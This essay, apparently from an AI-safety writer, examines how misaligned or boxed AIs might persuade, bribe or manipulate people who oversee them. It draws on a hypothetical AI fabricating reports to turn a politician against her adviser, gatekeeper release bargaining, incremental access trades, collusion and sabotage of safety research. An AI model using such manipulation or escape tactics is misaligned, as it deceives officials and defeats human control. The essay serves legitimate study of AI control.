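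Cody Rushing (2026) makes this case in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online post about AI advisers in government. He has run tabletop exercises based on AI 2027, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. Players must decide how persuasive the AIs have become once the systems do every remote job better than people and speed up AI research a hundredfold. He thinks most players underestimate how persuasive such AIs would be. A critic replied in the comments, but the two disagreed less than the post's title suggests.

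### Why a salesman is the wrong picture

Rushing writes that people who imagine a persuasive AI tend to picture a salesman. A customer knows that a salesman wants something from her and can be on her guard. But if an adviser is nearly always right, it is in her interest to believe it. It then matters whether she notices that one piece of advice is wrong and cares enough about the truth to look into it.

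The incentive to defer can be strong. Suppose a minister answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, her AI adviser answers them correctly 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 32 per cent of questions, and the AI will be right in about 89 per cent of those disagreements, so she should side with it unless she has some special reason for doubt. If the AI deliberately misleads her on one question in a thousand, its accuracy hardly changes and siding with it is still a good policy on average, but following that policy means she also accepts the lies.

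In Rushing's example, an AI wants a busy politician to believe that her longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. She once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI tells her its suspicion about the adviser in its usual helpful tone. Her chief of staff mentions that he has hardly been at work. The AI fabricates a think tank report purporting to show that his foreign policy advice has been poor, as well as some of the emails she receives from voters demanding action on an issue he told her to ignore. When she asks the AI for evidence on the other side, it gives her the weakest arguments available. She thinks hard but stays uncertain, so she relies on the AI because it has proved to be her most capable adviser.

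None of this requires a brilliant argument. In Rushing's example, six other sources confirm the claim, but all of them trace back to the same AI, so part of the effect comes from counting one source several times. Suppose the politician starts with a 5 per cent credence that her adviser is disloyal, and that each report is three times as likely to reach her if he is disloyal as if he is loyal. Six independent reports would raise her credence to about 97 per cent. If the six are really one report repeated, it should rise only to about 14 per cent. Kamenica's limit on what a speaker can make a listener believe doesn't help her here, because she can't allow for the AI's motives when she doesn't know the reports come from it.

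Rushing suspects that the AI would seldom need to lie outright, since it could draw attention to some evidence and leave out the rest, though he admits he hasn't argued for this at length. People also tend to believe what they hear often and what their colleagues believe, and those colleagues would be consulting the AI too. The AI could present almost any request as good for the politician's re-election. Rushing thinks a habit of checking claims would be the hardest thing for it to get around, but he expects most officials not to check. He thinks such an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as turning against a trusted adviser, but not to believe that 1 + 1 = 3.

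He says officials are already coming to rely on AI, and cites a January 2026 announcement by the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the AI model Grok would run inside the Pentagon's network alongside Google's. A reader added a case from England, where police decided to ban Israeli football fans from a match and cited evidence that an AI had made up, including a visit to Britain by their team that never happened. The AI presumably had no plan to mislead anyone, and the police relied on its output anyway. But people discovered the error, and according to the reader the local police chief resigned over it. This gives some support to those who expect the truth to come out, at least when an invention is easy to check and the people it harms have a reason to check it.

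Rushing is less hopeful that the truth will come out. He points to the years when tobacco executives claimed that smoking was safe. The executives are a poor model for a politician with an AI adviser, because they made money from the claim and may not have believed it. His better argument is that an AI that decides what a politician reads may never show her the correction, or may summarise it unfairly.

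### The comparison with human advisers

The critic thinks AI advisers would be in much the same position as human technical advisers, who are often misaligned themselves because they exaggerate the threats their own field studies or have political biases. Politicians trust human advisers too much or too little, which is a problem but "has not been deadly to democracies". The critic expects, with low confidence, that AI advisers would cause trouble on roughly the same scale unless they are superintelligent at persuasion or decision-making. The critic also asks what catastrophic thing an AI could convince people of that ordinary advisers could not.

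The comparison usefully draws on how governments have coped with biased advice, but whether they would cope as well with AI depends on what protected them before. Rushing replies that biased advisers have found it difficult to influence many decision makers at once, and that the decision makers did nearly all of the important thinking themselves. They judged whether a claim was true, asked what the adviser stood to gain and talked to people who disagreed. He expects an AI to act as both executive assistant and trusted adviser, and to summarise the documents and conversations that a politician would need for that thinking. Human advisers also have different biases, which partly cancel out. A general and a finance official may each exaggerate, but about different things. If both take their advice from the same AI, they may make the same mistake.

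Rushing says that many individually harmless decisions could together be catastrophic, or that a few important ones could matter a great deal, such as dismissing a particular adviser; he has no single catastrophic belief in mind. This is rather vague, and human advisers also get their way on many small decisions. The answer can be more specific for a boxed AI, because an AI that its operators consult about everything would have a chance to recommend each small grant of access on the way to its release.

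On the other hand, the AI in Rushing's example is not boxed. It sends emails, writes reports for outside organisations and influences what people see on social media, whereas an oracle communicates only with its operators. A gatekeeper would still learn about an oracle's behaviour partly from the oracle itself if her laboratory used it to summarise test results and incident reports. The laboratory can avoid this by giving the summarising to people or to a separate system, which is much easier than keeping AI out of everything a politician reads.

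The critic also expects developers to limit what their systems say on the biggest issues, such as whether AIs are misaligned or conscious. Rushing agrees that they may, but doesn't know whether such limits would be enough, especially if developers find it hard to train an AI to do what they want. Goldhaber warns in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* that many companies building AI advisers would have a strong incentive to push subtly against concerns about catastrophic risk. If such a company controlled what its AI said about AI safety, it might replace the system's bias with its own.

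A request for access may not raise any big issue either. Suppose an engineer asks a boxed AI why overnight calculations keep failing, and it answers, correctly, that it could prevent the failures if it had permission to restart the machines. A rule about how the AI discusses misalignment would not stop that answer. *AI as Strategist*, which presents a mathematical model of decision-making in organisations, suggests why she might accept the answer. The model assumes that AI does well where data are plentiful but has trouble gaining credibility where a decision depends on judgement. It follows that an AI needs less formal authority where its analysis is better. Whether to trust an AI with more freedom is a matter of judgement, but the engineer asked about failing calculations, and she has good reason to believe the AI on that subject.

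### Whether to call it persuasion

When Rushing explained which systems he meant, the critic realised the two of them had been imagining different ones. AI 2027 numbers its fictional AIs in order of ability. The critic usually thinks about systems between Agent-3 and Agent-4, while Rushing was describing something between Agent-4 and Agent-5. The critic agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to systems like Rushing's on every question of strategy.

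So both expect trouble when AIs are very capable and decision makers can no longer follow events. They differ on how much ability this would take and how soon AIs might have it. Rushing expects AIs to become this good at persuasion and decision-making early enough to influence an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves AI. He also doubts they would need to be especially persuasive.

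The critic had set a stricter condition for disaster. Decision makers would have to be unable to understand what was happening, even with help from advisers who argued against one another, and the simple default actions would have to have become catastrophic. The second part matters for a boxed AI because the gatekeeper's default is to leave the box closed. As long as that is safe, she can refuse without doing harm, however confused she is. Her confusion becomes dangerous when refusing would also do serious harm.

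They also disagree about what to call the problem. The critic would call it "temptation to defer on every strategy question due to AI competence", and finds it odd that a post with "extremely persuasive" in its title depends so little on persuasive ability. This seems right, and the name matters because it affects which precautions people think of. A laboratory worried about persuasion might train its gatekeepers to resist clever arguments. That training would do little for the engineer with the failing calculations, who asked for advice and got a good answer. The critic thinks the real task is to build advisers that people can safely defer to once they can no longer keep up. It may be very hard to confirm that an adviser meets this standard because, as Goldhaber notes, it might be too difficult to check that an AI's advice is wise.

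Rushing suggests some partial remedies. Governments could avoid giving copies of an AI a large shared memory through which to coordinate, and could place AIs with conflicting goals where they would catch each other's lies. He doesn't expect these measures to be enough. The AIs might collude, and if one did expose another's lie, an official might dismiss it as an ordinary mistake or start trusting the AI that exposed it. He also thinks that officials who became distrustful would work more slowly and lose out to those who didn't.

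Armstrong had proposed a similar check for oracles in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to *Thinking inside the box*. The operators put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. A lie succeeds only if every oracle happens to tell it, which is unlikely if their motives differ and none knows the others' motives. A laboratory could do this more easily than a government, because it controls what each oracle sees. But someone has to question every oracle and compare the answers, and a gatekeeper who relies on one oracle to save time may not bother.

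### Dependence on an oracle

The same paper lists "simply becoming dependent" on an oracle as a danger, alongside traps and social engineering. Armstrong warns that an oracle could become so important to the economy or society that "we dare not turn it off, whatever it does".

Suppose a country's electricity grid runs on schedules that an oracle works out each day, and the operators catch it in a serious lie. They may lose all trust in it and still have no other way to produce tomorrow's schedule. In the earlier example of 20 gatekeepers, release became unlikely once the laboratory was ready to shut the AI down at the first report of an offer. The laboratory loses that protection if it depends on the AI too much to shut it down.

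An oracle that nobody dares turn off may still be in its box, but dependence on it makes the box harder to maintain. Armstrong suggests resetting an oracle after each run to prevent some long-term plans, and restricting its answers to "yes", "no" or "undetermined" to slow down manipulation. The grid operators couldn't run a grid on answers like these. If they had come to depend on detailed schedules before anyone proposed the restriction, they would have to choose between the precaution and the electricity supply. A company that depended on an oracle for revenue could face a similar choice.

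### What a persuasion ceiling would still prevent

On this view, a persuasion ceiling would offer little protection, because the ceiling defined earlier applies to a single conversation. The chance that a gatekeeper gives in could still rise over a thousand conversations in which the AI was right. Formal models of reputation and experiments on trust in machines can address how fast trust grows with such a record.

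The people in these examples also had no opinion for the AI to change. The politician had not considered whether her adviser was disloyal, and the engineer had no view on who should restart the machines. A test of how often arguments change people's minds could therefore find a low rate and miss both cases. A laboratory reassured by that result might let its staff consult the AI more freely, and so come to rely on it sooner.

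A ceiling would still matter to a gatekeeper with a firm rule, such as never giving the AI a network connection. The AI would have to persuade her to break the rule, and its record on other subjects might not be enough. Rushing's own claim is much weaker than the claim that an AI can make people believe anything. But the rule protects her only if she recognises that it covers the request, and the engineer may see permission to restart a few machines as routine maintenance.

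## What experiments on AI persuasion show about a ceiling

A persuasion ceiling would limit the probability that a gatekeeper gives in, but nobody has measured that probability. Since 2024, researchers have run large experiments on how much AI-generated text changes people's political opinions, and a few on whether it gets people to sign petitions or give money away. These results are only indirect evidence about the ceiling, but there is little better evidence.

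### Larger models and single messages

The "ceiling" in Bocconi University's account comes from a study of single messages. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten US political issues and tested them in a survey experiment with 25,982 people. One message of about 200 words from an average-sized model moved opinion 5.77 percentage points toward the position it argued for, about as much as a message from a human writer. Larger models did only slightly better. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the strongest models of the time, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

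*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the paper, fitted a curve that rises with the logarithm of model size. Its slope implies about 2.9 extra points for each tenfold increase in model size. Bocconi University describes a better-fitting curve, which implies a gain of less than 1 point for a model ten times larger than the best of 2024. The first curve is evidence of diminishing returns rather than a ceiling, because a logarithm never levels off.

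The argument for an actual ceiling depends on why larger models were more persuasive. Their advantage shrank toward zero once the researchers controlled for whether a message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. The best models already did all three perfectly, so if size helps in no other way, making models larger should add little persuasiveness. The researchers put the ceiling at about 12 points and warned that it could be higher for models trained specifically to persuade.

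### How training and conversation raised the figure

A second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested that possibility. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a message from it, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent.

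Size mattered here too, but less than later training and prompting. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Training models to persuade made them up to 51 per cent more persuasive. The most successful method generated at least 12 possible replies, used a second model to predict how far each would change the listener's mind, and sent the one with the highest prediction. It raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Telling models to use facts and evidence raised the effect by 27 per cent, from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the listener never added more than 1 point.

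The gains came with a loss of accuracy. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. But the false claims don't seem to explain the gains, since a model told to make things up made more of them and was not significantly more persuasive. A gatekeeper who checked every claim and threw out the false ones might therefore still be persuaded by the rest.

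The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most effective methods would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who began by disagreeing. That is well above the earlier figure of 12, although the two figures come from different countries and different kinds of contact. A limit estimated for one way of presenting arguments may therefore not hold for another. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that people have hard psychological limits on how far anyone can persuade them, but their experiments don't show where such a limit would lie.

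Averages would also be a poor guide to a gatekeeper's behaviour even if they levelled off. An average shift of 14 points could mean that everybody moved by 14, or that one person in seven moved by almost 100 and the others not at all. The second case would be much more dangerous for a laboratory with several gatekeepers.

### AI against expert persuaders

The experiments that Clark reported, in which AI beat expert humans, bear on the different question of whether the best human persuaders are already close to the limit. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four preregistered experiments, whose plans were published before data collection, involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, such as abolishing the two-child benefit cap, exchanged text messages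 with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unpolitical.

The researchers tried hard to help the human debaters compete. The debaters chose the issues, and the best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
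| 132 online workers chosen at random | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | Four days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week with the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Three weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two further sessions of 4 hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |

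No individual layperson or debater stood out either. The best of them, a coached debater, moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, look through their own past conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards they wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their gain of 1.0 point was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's lead narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1 when each round of debaters is compared with the AI in the same experiment.

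Debaters had typically written 54 words in about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. The researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, and it tied with the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

These results suggest that the best human persuaders don't mark the limit of what words can do. There may still be a limit, though, and an AI that persuades better than any human could be close to it.

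### What slowing the AI down suggests about a box

Part of the AI's advantage seems to depend on how much text reaches the listener, which a laboratory can restrict. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasiveness. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the reported increase implies that the coached debaters made only four or five claims each, and on that measure alone the slowed AI should have beaten them.

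The limits also gave only partial protection. They removed about 4.2 of the AI's nearly 14 points and left it as persuasive as a champion debater who had trained for the occasion. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. If the total number of claims matters more than the pace, a slow AI might recover the difference by talking for three times as long. A laboratory would then need to limit how much its gatekeepers read as well as how fast the text arrives. That would be impractical for an oracle whose useful answers run to many pages.

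An offer takes far fewer words than an argument. "I can cure your son if you connect me" is nine words. A cap of 51 words per message would make it harder for the AI to prove that the cure works, but would not stop it from offering the cure.

### Changing what people do

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a fundraising firm whose staff had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. In the June 2026 version of the paper, the AI raised donations by 17.2 pence over the control group and the canvassers raised them by 6.4 pence. The AI's lead of 10.8 pence is more certain than the ratio of nearly three to one, which is rough because the canvassers' true effect could have been anywhere from about zero to 12.8 pence.

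When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, the changes of opinion had faded substantially, whether the persuader had been human or AI. They could no longer detect any effect on donations. This fading offers a gatekeeper little protection, because she may regret her decision to release the AI a month later and be unable to reverse it.

A ceiling on changes of opinion might not limit behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this on 14,779 British adults, who talked with an AI about one of eight real petitions. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to another website and entered their names and email addresses. Talking with the AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 in the second. The versions of the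 AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Instructions to give information about the issue changed opinions effectively but increased signing the least of eight strategies.

The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in both experiments, but with only 15 versions of the AI in one and eight in the other, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected. Still, a low ceiling on opinion change doesn't show that people won't act. Changes of opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the petition, and extra signatures mostly from people who already had. In a laboratory, the second group would correspond to gatekeepers who already half believe that release is a good idea. An AI would only need to get them to act on that belief.

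People may be harder to influence when more money is at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to charity. Some first discussed the decision with an AI and others with a human adviser, but neither changed how they split the money. The size of the sum may not explain the difference from the Save the Children experiment, because the AI there had instructions to win donations, whereas this study tested advice.

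### What the experiments leave out

These participants had no duty to refuse and little reason to be on their guard. Someone who changed her answer about the monarchy broke no promise and let nobody down. The AI-box game was more realistic in this respect, because its gatekeepers had resolved in advance to say no.

The AI also never rewarded or punished anyone. It could describe what a donation would do for a child, but it could not pay the donor or take away her bonus. The donation experiment therefore provides evidence about appeals to generosity but no direct evidence about bribes.

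Contact was also short, usually under 15 minutes, though some researchers have studied longer contact. *Talk2AI* (2026) presents conversations between AI systems and 770 Italian adults over four rounds. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), an experiment on romance scams, participants exchanged messages with a human and an AI for seven days. The AI earned more trust than the human and significantly more compliance, at 46 per cent. But it was instructed never to reveal that it was an AI, whereas a boxed AI's gatekeepers know they are talking to one.

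Most of the experiments measured opinions, and the others measured acts that required little of participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* notes that earlier work concentrated on public policy and on participants in Britain and the United States. A real gatekeeper's training and fear of disaster would probably make her harder to sway than a survey participant, but a real reward or a year of working with the AI could make her easier to sway. The experiments don't show which of these influences would be stronger.

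### An experiment to separate argument from incentive

The man who settled his prediction market against his own intentions had heard arguments and been offered money, so his case can't show which led him to do it. A controlled experiment could test the two separately, and it would need only small sums of money.

Suppose each participant guards £10 that researchers have set aside for a charity. She can press a button to release the AI from an imaginary box, but a computer has already decided, with even odds, whether pressing it will lose the charity the £10. She sees some ambiguous test results about whether it will, and is told to press only if she thinks the chance of a loss is below 10 per cent. The instruction gives her a duty to refuse otherwise, and the charity's money gives her a reason to care about that duty.

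The researchers assign people at random to four groups. In the first, the AI talks about something irrelevant. In the second, it argues from the test results that pressing is safe, but promises nothing. In the third, it only tells participants that they will receive £5 if they press. The fourth group gets both the argument and the offer. The researchers guarantee the £5 and say so, which makes participants nearly certain that the offer is real. A fifth group could get the same offer but be warned that the money will arrive only half the time, to test how much credibility matters.

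The main outcome is whether she presses the button. Just before deciding, she estimates the chance that the charity will lose its money, and earns a small payment if her estimate is accurate. The most informative figure is the share of people who press the button despite putting that chance above 10 per cent. If the offer raises this share and the argument doesn't, people are releasing the AI for money while still believing that release is too risky. If people who heard only the offer also lower their estimates, the money has probably encouraged wishful thinking.

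To look for a ceiling, the researchers would repeat the second and fourth conditions with models ranging from weak to strong. Suppose the share of people who press levels off at 15 per cent with argument alone, but at 40 per cent when the AI can also offer £5. Argument would then have a real ceiling, but the AI could exceed it by making an offer. If the £5 made no difference, that would support the view that offers add little, at least for small sums. Detecting a rise from 10 to 15 per cent between two groups would take about 680 people in each, well within the size of the studies above.

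In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the AI was free to lie, and its instructions stated that participants had signed a waiver and would learn the correct answers afterwards. A similar waiver would spoil this experiment, because people who expect lies will discount the offer. It would be better to promise participants that they won't be deceived about the money, as the lottery study did, and to let the AI select evidence but not invent it. Participants would agree beforehand to talk with an AI that may try to get them to break their instructions. They could leave at any time with their full fee, and the researchers would explain everything at the end.

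Threats are harder to test. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) instructed its AI agents not to threaten participants. An acceptable experiment might let the AI withhold a £2 bonus if the consent form had mentioned the possibility. This would measure how people respond to a small, certain loss, but it would reveal very little about how a frightened gatekeeper would behave. No ethics committee should approve an experiment that really frightened the gatekeeper.

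## Whether a boxed AI can make an offer worth accepting

In that experiment the researchers would guarantee the £5, but nobody guarantees what a boxed AI offers. If the AI promises the gatekeeper a treatment after its release, it has to make her believe the promise. If it offers her the treatment now in exchange for its release, it can prove that it has one only by revealing it, and she would then have the treatment without releasing the AI.

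### Promises that nothing enforces

A gatekeeper can't sue an AI for breaking a secret bargain, so a promise about what happens after release is only as reliable as the AI's reasons for keeping it. Release weakens those reasons. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) draws on the idea, from the study of war, that a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger.

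Mohseni models a bargain between humanity and AI systems over how to divide resources. If the AI doesn't care about people, they can hold it to good terms only while it needs something they supply or while they can do it serious damage. Suppose it needs nothing. Let x be the share of resources that would leave people as well off as they were before AI existed, and let γ be the damage they can do if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce. Some agreement that the AI prefers to a breakdown will leave people better off than before only if

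x < γ.

With the formula Mohseni uses for human welfare, an AI that makes resources ten times as productive brings x down to a tenth. People would then have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's output. This gets harder as the AI becomes more capable, because the same damage is a smaller fraction of what it can produce.

A gatekeeper who wants to know how to treat her son is asking for far less than a tenth of everything. Telling her would take a powerful AI almost no effort, and it might do so if it cared about people even slightly. But an AI that cared about nobody would have no reason to make even that effort.

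Small releases are different because the laboratory can still punish a broken promise. If the AI gets access to one database and then fails to deliver, the operators can cut it off again, which they couldn't do after a full release. Its promises are therefore most believable when it asks for little. A gatekeeper who has watched it keep ten promises made in exchange for small releases has seen only how it behaves when someone can punish it.

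### Arrow's paradox

If the AI gives an answer on the spot, nobody has to trust it to deliver later, but the AI faces a problem that Arrow identified in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer of information doesn't know what it is worth until he has it, and then he has no need to pay, because the seller can't take it back.

Patents partly solve the problem for inventors, though Arrow thought no amount of legal protection could make information fully ownable, because using it productively reveals at least some of it. A boxed AI has no legal protection. If it shows the laboratory how to build a better battery, the laboratory can build the battery without releasing the AI.

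Arrow suggested that a buyer might judge information by the average value of similar information in the past. A laboratory that had received hundreds of good answers from its oracle might then pay something for the next one without seeing it. Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, argues that buyers can also know beforehand whether the information is relevant to them, but not whether the seller has been able to acquire it and will disclose it reliably. The gatekeeper with a sick son can know what a cure would be worth to her without reading the formula. An oracle's users are often in her position, because they choose the questions. A good record could settle her doubts about the AI's ability, leaving its honesty as the main obstacle.

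### Paying in instalments

Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Selling Information*, study an agent who can prove her competence to a firm but risks getting nothing for the proof. They show when it is best for her to give away part of her information at the start and sell the rest gradually.

A simple example shows why this could help a boxed AI. Suppose it has a battery design in ten parts, each worth 10 to the laboratory, and wants ten software tools in return. Each tool adds risk that the laboratory counts as a loss of 6. The laboratory thinks the AI is equally likely to deliver the whole design or nothing. Granting all ten tools at once would mean a loss of 60 for an expected gain of 50, so the laboratory refuses.

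Suppose the laboratory grants one tool at a time and stops if a part fails to arrive. The first exchange has an expected loss of 1, but it has an even chance of leading to nine more, each with a gain of 4, so the plan is worth 17. If the AI gives away the first part as a sample, the plan is worth 23. The laboratory now has good reason to accept a trade it would have refused as a single bargain, although the AI is no more trustworthy. Even if the AI took the tenth tool and kept back the tenth part, the laboratory would have received 90 and given up 60.

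Access differs from money, however, because one tool can make the next more dangerous. If successive tools do the laboratory 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 units of harm, it breaks even on the fifth exchange and is worse off with every later one, so it should stop halfway even if the AI is perfectly honest.

The example also assumes that each part is useful alone. *Selling Information* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2010), an earlier version of the paper, likewise assumes that the seller's evidence is divisible. Suppose instead that the design is worth 100 when complete and nothing until then. After nine exchanges at 6 each, the laboratory has given up 54 and has nothing it can use. It would still gain by granting access for the last part if that meant giving up anything less than 100, so it could give up almost 154 in total for something worth 100. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) connects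 Arrow's paradox with this problem, which economists call hold-up, in which someone who has made an investment they can't recover can be exploited in later bargaining.

Schlegel and Sun's remedy for the paradox is a buyer that can inspect information and then forget it if it decides not to buy. A language model can do this, unlike a person, if it runs on sealed hardware that deletes what it has read. In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024), software agents with this ability traded in a simulated marketplace, and inspection led to better answers. Such a buyer would help a boxed AI, because a second model could confirm that the battery design worked without the laboratory learning how. But the laboratory owns the second model and has little reason to agree to make it forget unless the laboratory already intends to deal fairly.

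Hörner and Skrzypacz find that the agent can capture only part of the value of her information by herself, but can capture the maximum possible with the help of a third party. For a boxed AI, the third party might be someone who holds the design until the laboratory grants the access. The laboratory would have to let the AI send the design to that person, which would already be a small release.

### Getting the answer without paying

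A laboratory can reset a boxed AI and ask again, which a buyer can't usually do to a human seller. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* points out that an AI forgets a negotiation by default, while the people keep whatever they learned from it. Suppose the battery design has ten parts, and each fresh copy gives away one at random as a free sample. The laboratory would have all ten after about 29 conversations on average. An AI that foresaw this would always give away the same part.

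The laboratory can also ask another model. If a second system could produce the design in six months, the first system's answer is worth only what the laboratory would lose by waiting. This competition fails if both systems refuse to help unless they are given access, which seems more likely if they are copies or have similar goals.

The laboratory can also retrain the AI, rewarding complete answers until it stops holding parts back. To do this, the laboratory must be able to tell a complete answer from a partial one. That is easy for a mathematical proof, which a program can check line by line, but very hard for an economic plan. The plan's results take years to appear, other events affect them, and nobody can see what would have happened without the plan.

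A boxed AI can show that a proof is sound, but the laboratory can also train other systems to find proofs, because it can grade their attempts. If the AI offers an economic plan instead, it is harder to replace or retrain, but the laboratory has less reason to believe the plan is good. The AI's best chance is an answer that people can check quickly, that no other system can supply, and that somebody needs soon. A treatment that visibly worked within days might qualify. The laboratory may be able to retrain or replace the AI, but a gatekeeper considering a private offer may not have the authority to do so, and she can't ask her colleagues for help without revealing the offer.

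An answer that passes a check can still be harmful. For example, a program can do everything the laboratory asked for but contain a flaw that the AI could exploit later. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, an online post, makes a similar point about training data written by an AI. People may easily confirm that the data improve another model's performance but struggle to rule out that the data also make that model secretly loyal to someone.

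### How people have responded to offers

The man who settled his prediction market against his own intentions had put the chance of anyone persuading him at about 20 per cent. Traders first tried to bribe him with the site's play money, but he already had plenty. He then conceded that $10,000 in donations that people would not otherwise have made would certainly be enough, and he eventually accepted about $4,000. He thought the bribes worked much better when combined with other kinds of persuasion.

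He settled the market before asking for proof of the donations, so he acted on promises he could not enforce. Everyone who had made a large pledge paid. But they belonged to a community he wrote a newsletter for, and they could expect to deal with him again. An AI that no longer needed its gatekeeper would not have that reason to keep its promise.

His main lesson, that pressure breeds counter-pressure, depended on the bargaining being public, among traders who stood to lose if he gave in. When an AI makes a private offer, nobody else is there to make a better one. One critic objected that a result anyone could change for $4,000 was a poor basis for general claims, and that someone who had held out would have drawn the opposite lesson. The man admitted he could have set the bar higher, but he had not wanted to be impossible to persuade, because that would have made the exercise pointless.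 This is best read as a report of one case, which shows that such an offer can succeed but not how often.

The stakes are much higher in spying. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985 with a letter that named three Soviet officers who were working for the United States. He asked for $100,000 for a package of documents to follow, and received $50,000. Over the years he delivered thousands of pages in more than 20 packages. He gave a sample and then sold the rest in pieces, which is very close to what Hörner and Skrzypacz describe. According to the FBI's affidavit, the Russians also told him that they were keeping about $800,000 for him in a Moscow bank. Hanssen wrote back that both sides knew the money was not really there for him, but he went on spying. But he had already received a good deal of cash and some diamonds, and a boxed AI can't hand over either.

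Hanssen was unusual in how much he earned. Katherine Herbig, who reviewed espionage by Americans for the US Defense Department in 2008, found that 80 per cent of those who had spied since 1990 received no payment, though some may have wanted money and been caught before they got any. She thought divided loyalties had become a more common motive. If the same is true of gatekeepers, a laboratory that watches only for bribes may miss someone who releases an AI out of sympathy for it.

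Prisons provide clearer examples of staff who were paid to break the rules. In April 2013 federal prosecutors charged 13 officers at Baltimore's city jail with helping a gang smuggle in phones and drugs. Some of the officers had sexual relationships with the gang's leader. The case qualifies the earlier argument that prisoners rarely talk their way out, though these prisoners had cash and associates outside the jail. Prosecutions can't show how often staff take bribes, since they cover only those who were caught.

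Experiments let researchers observe the kind of bribery that goes unreported. In a game that Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner described in 2002, one student played a firm and another a public official. The firm could pay the official, who could then keep the money and do nothing in return. The same pairs played many rounds, and many of them came to exchange bribes for favours even though nothing enforced the deal. Harm to other participants had no apparent effect on bribery, but a small risk that the pair would lose all their earnings significantly reduced it.

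These were students playing for modest sums, and none had a professional duty to refuse. Still, their behaviour weakens the protection Arrow's paradox seems to give. A buyer who already has the information does not need to pay for it, but people often return favours they could safely ignore. If the AI freely gave a gatekeeper a treatment that cured her son, she might feel that she owed it something. The finding that a small risk of a heavy penalty reduced bribery is more encouraging, because a laboratory could dismiss anyone it caught bargaining privately with the AI.

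### Deals that people offer to AIs

Some safety researchers have been considering the reverse bargain, in which people make the offer. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a deal in which a misaligned AI that is too weak to take over agrees to be safe and useful for a fixed period, and people promise to compensate it later if it complied. One example from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that the AI might reveal that it has been sabotaging safety research. The developers would pay a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests, and most of the money would stay in escrow until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

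A boxed AI might accept a deal because its alternatives are poor. It probably can't seize power, and its developers will soon replace it with a more capable system that may have different goals. But it can't rely on the courts to enforce the agreement, because it is not a legal person. *A taxonomy of barriers* gives the example of developers who transfer money to a bank account and give the AI the login details. Unless the AI spends the money immediately, somebody might take it back.

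The AI also has reason to doubt that an offer is real. Developers often place AI systems in invented situations to see how they behave. In the 2026 Transformer article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the Redwood researcher Alexa Pan says that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing that they are misaligned. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that companies publish a special phrase and use it only when they are telling an AI the truth. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* has a similar aim. Honesty would limit safety testing, though, since some tests work only if the AI believes something false.

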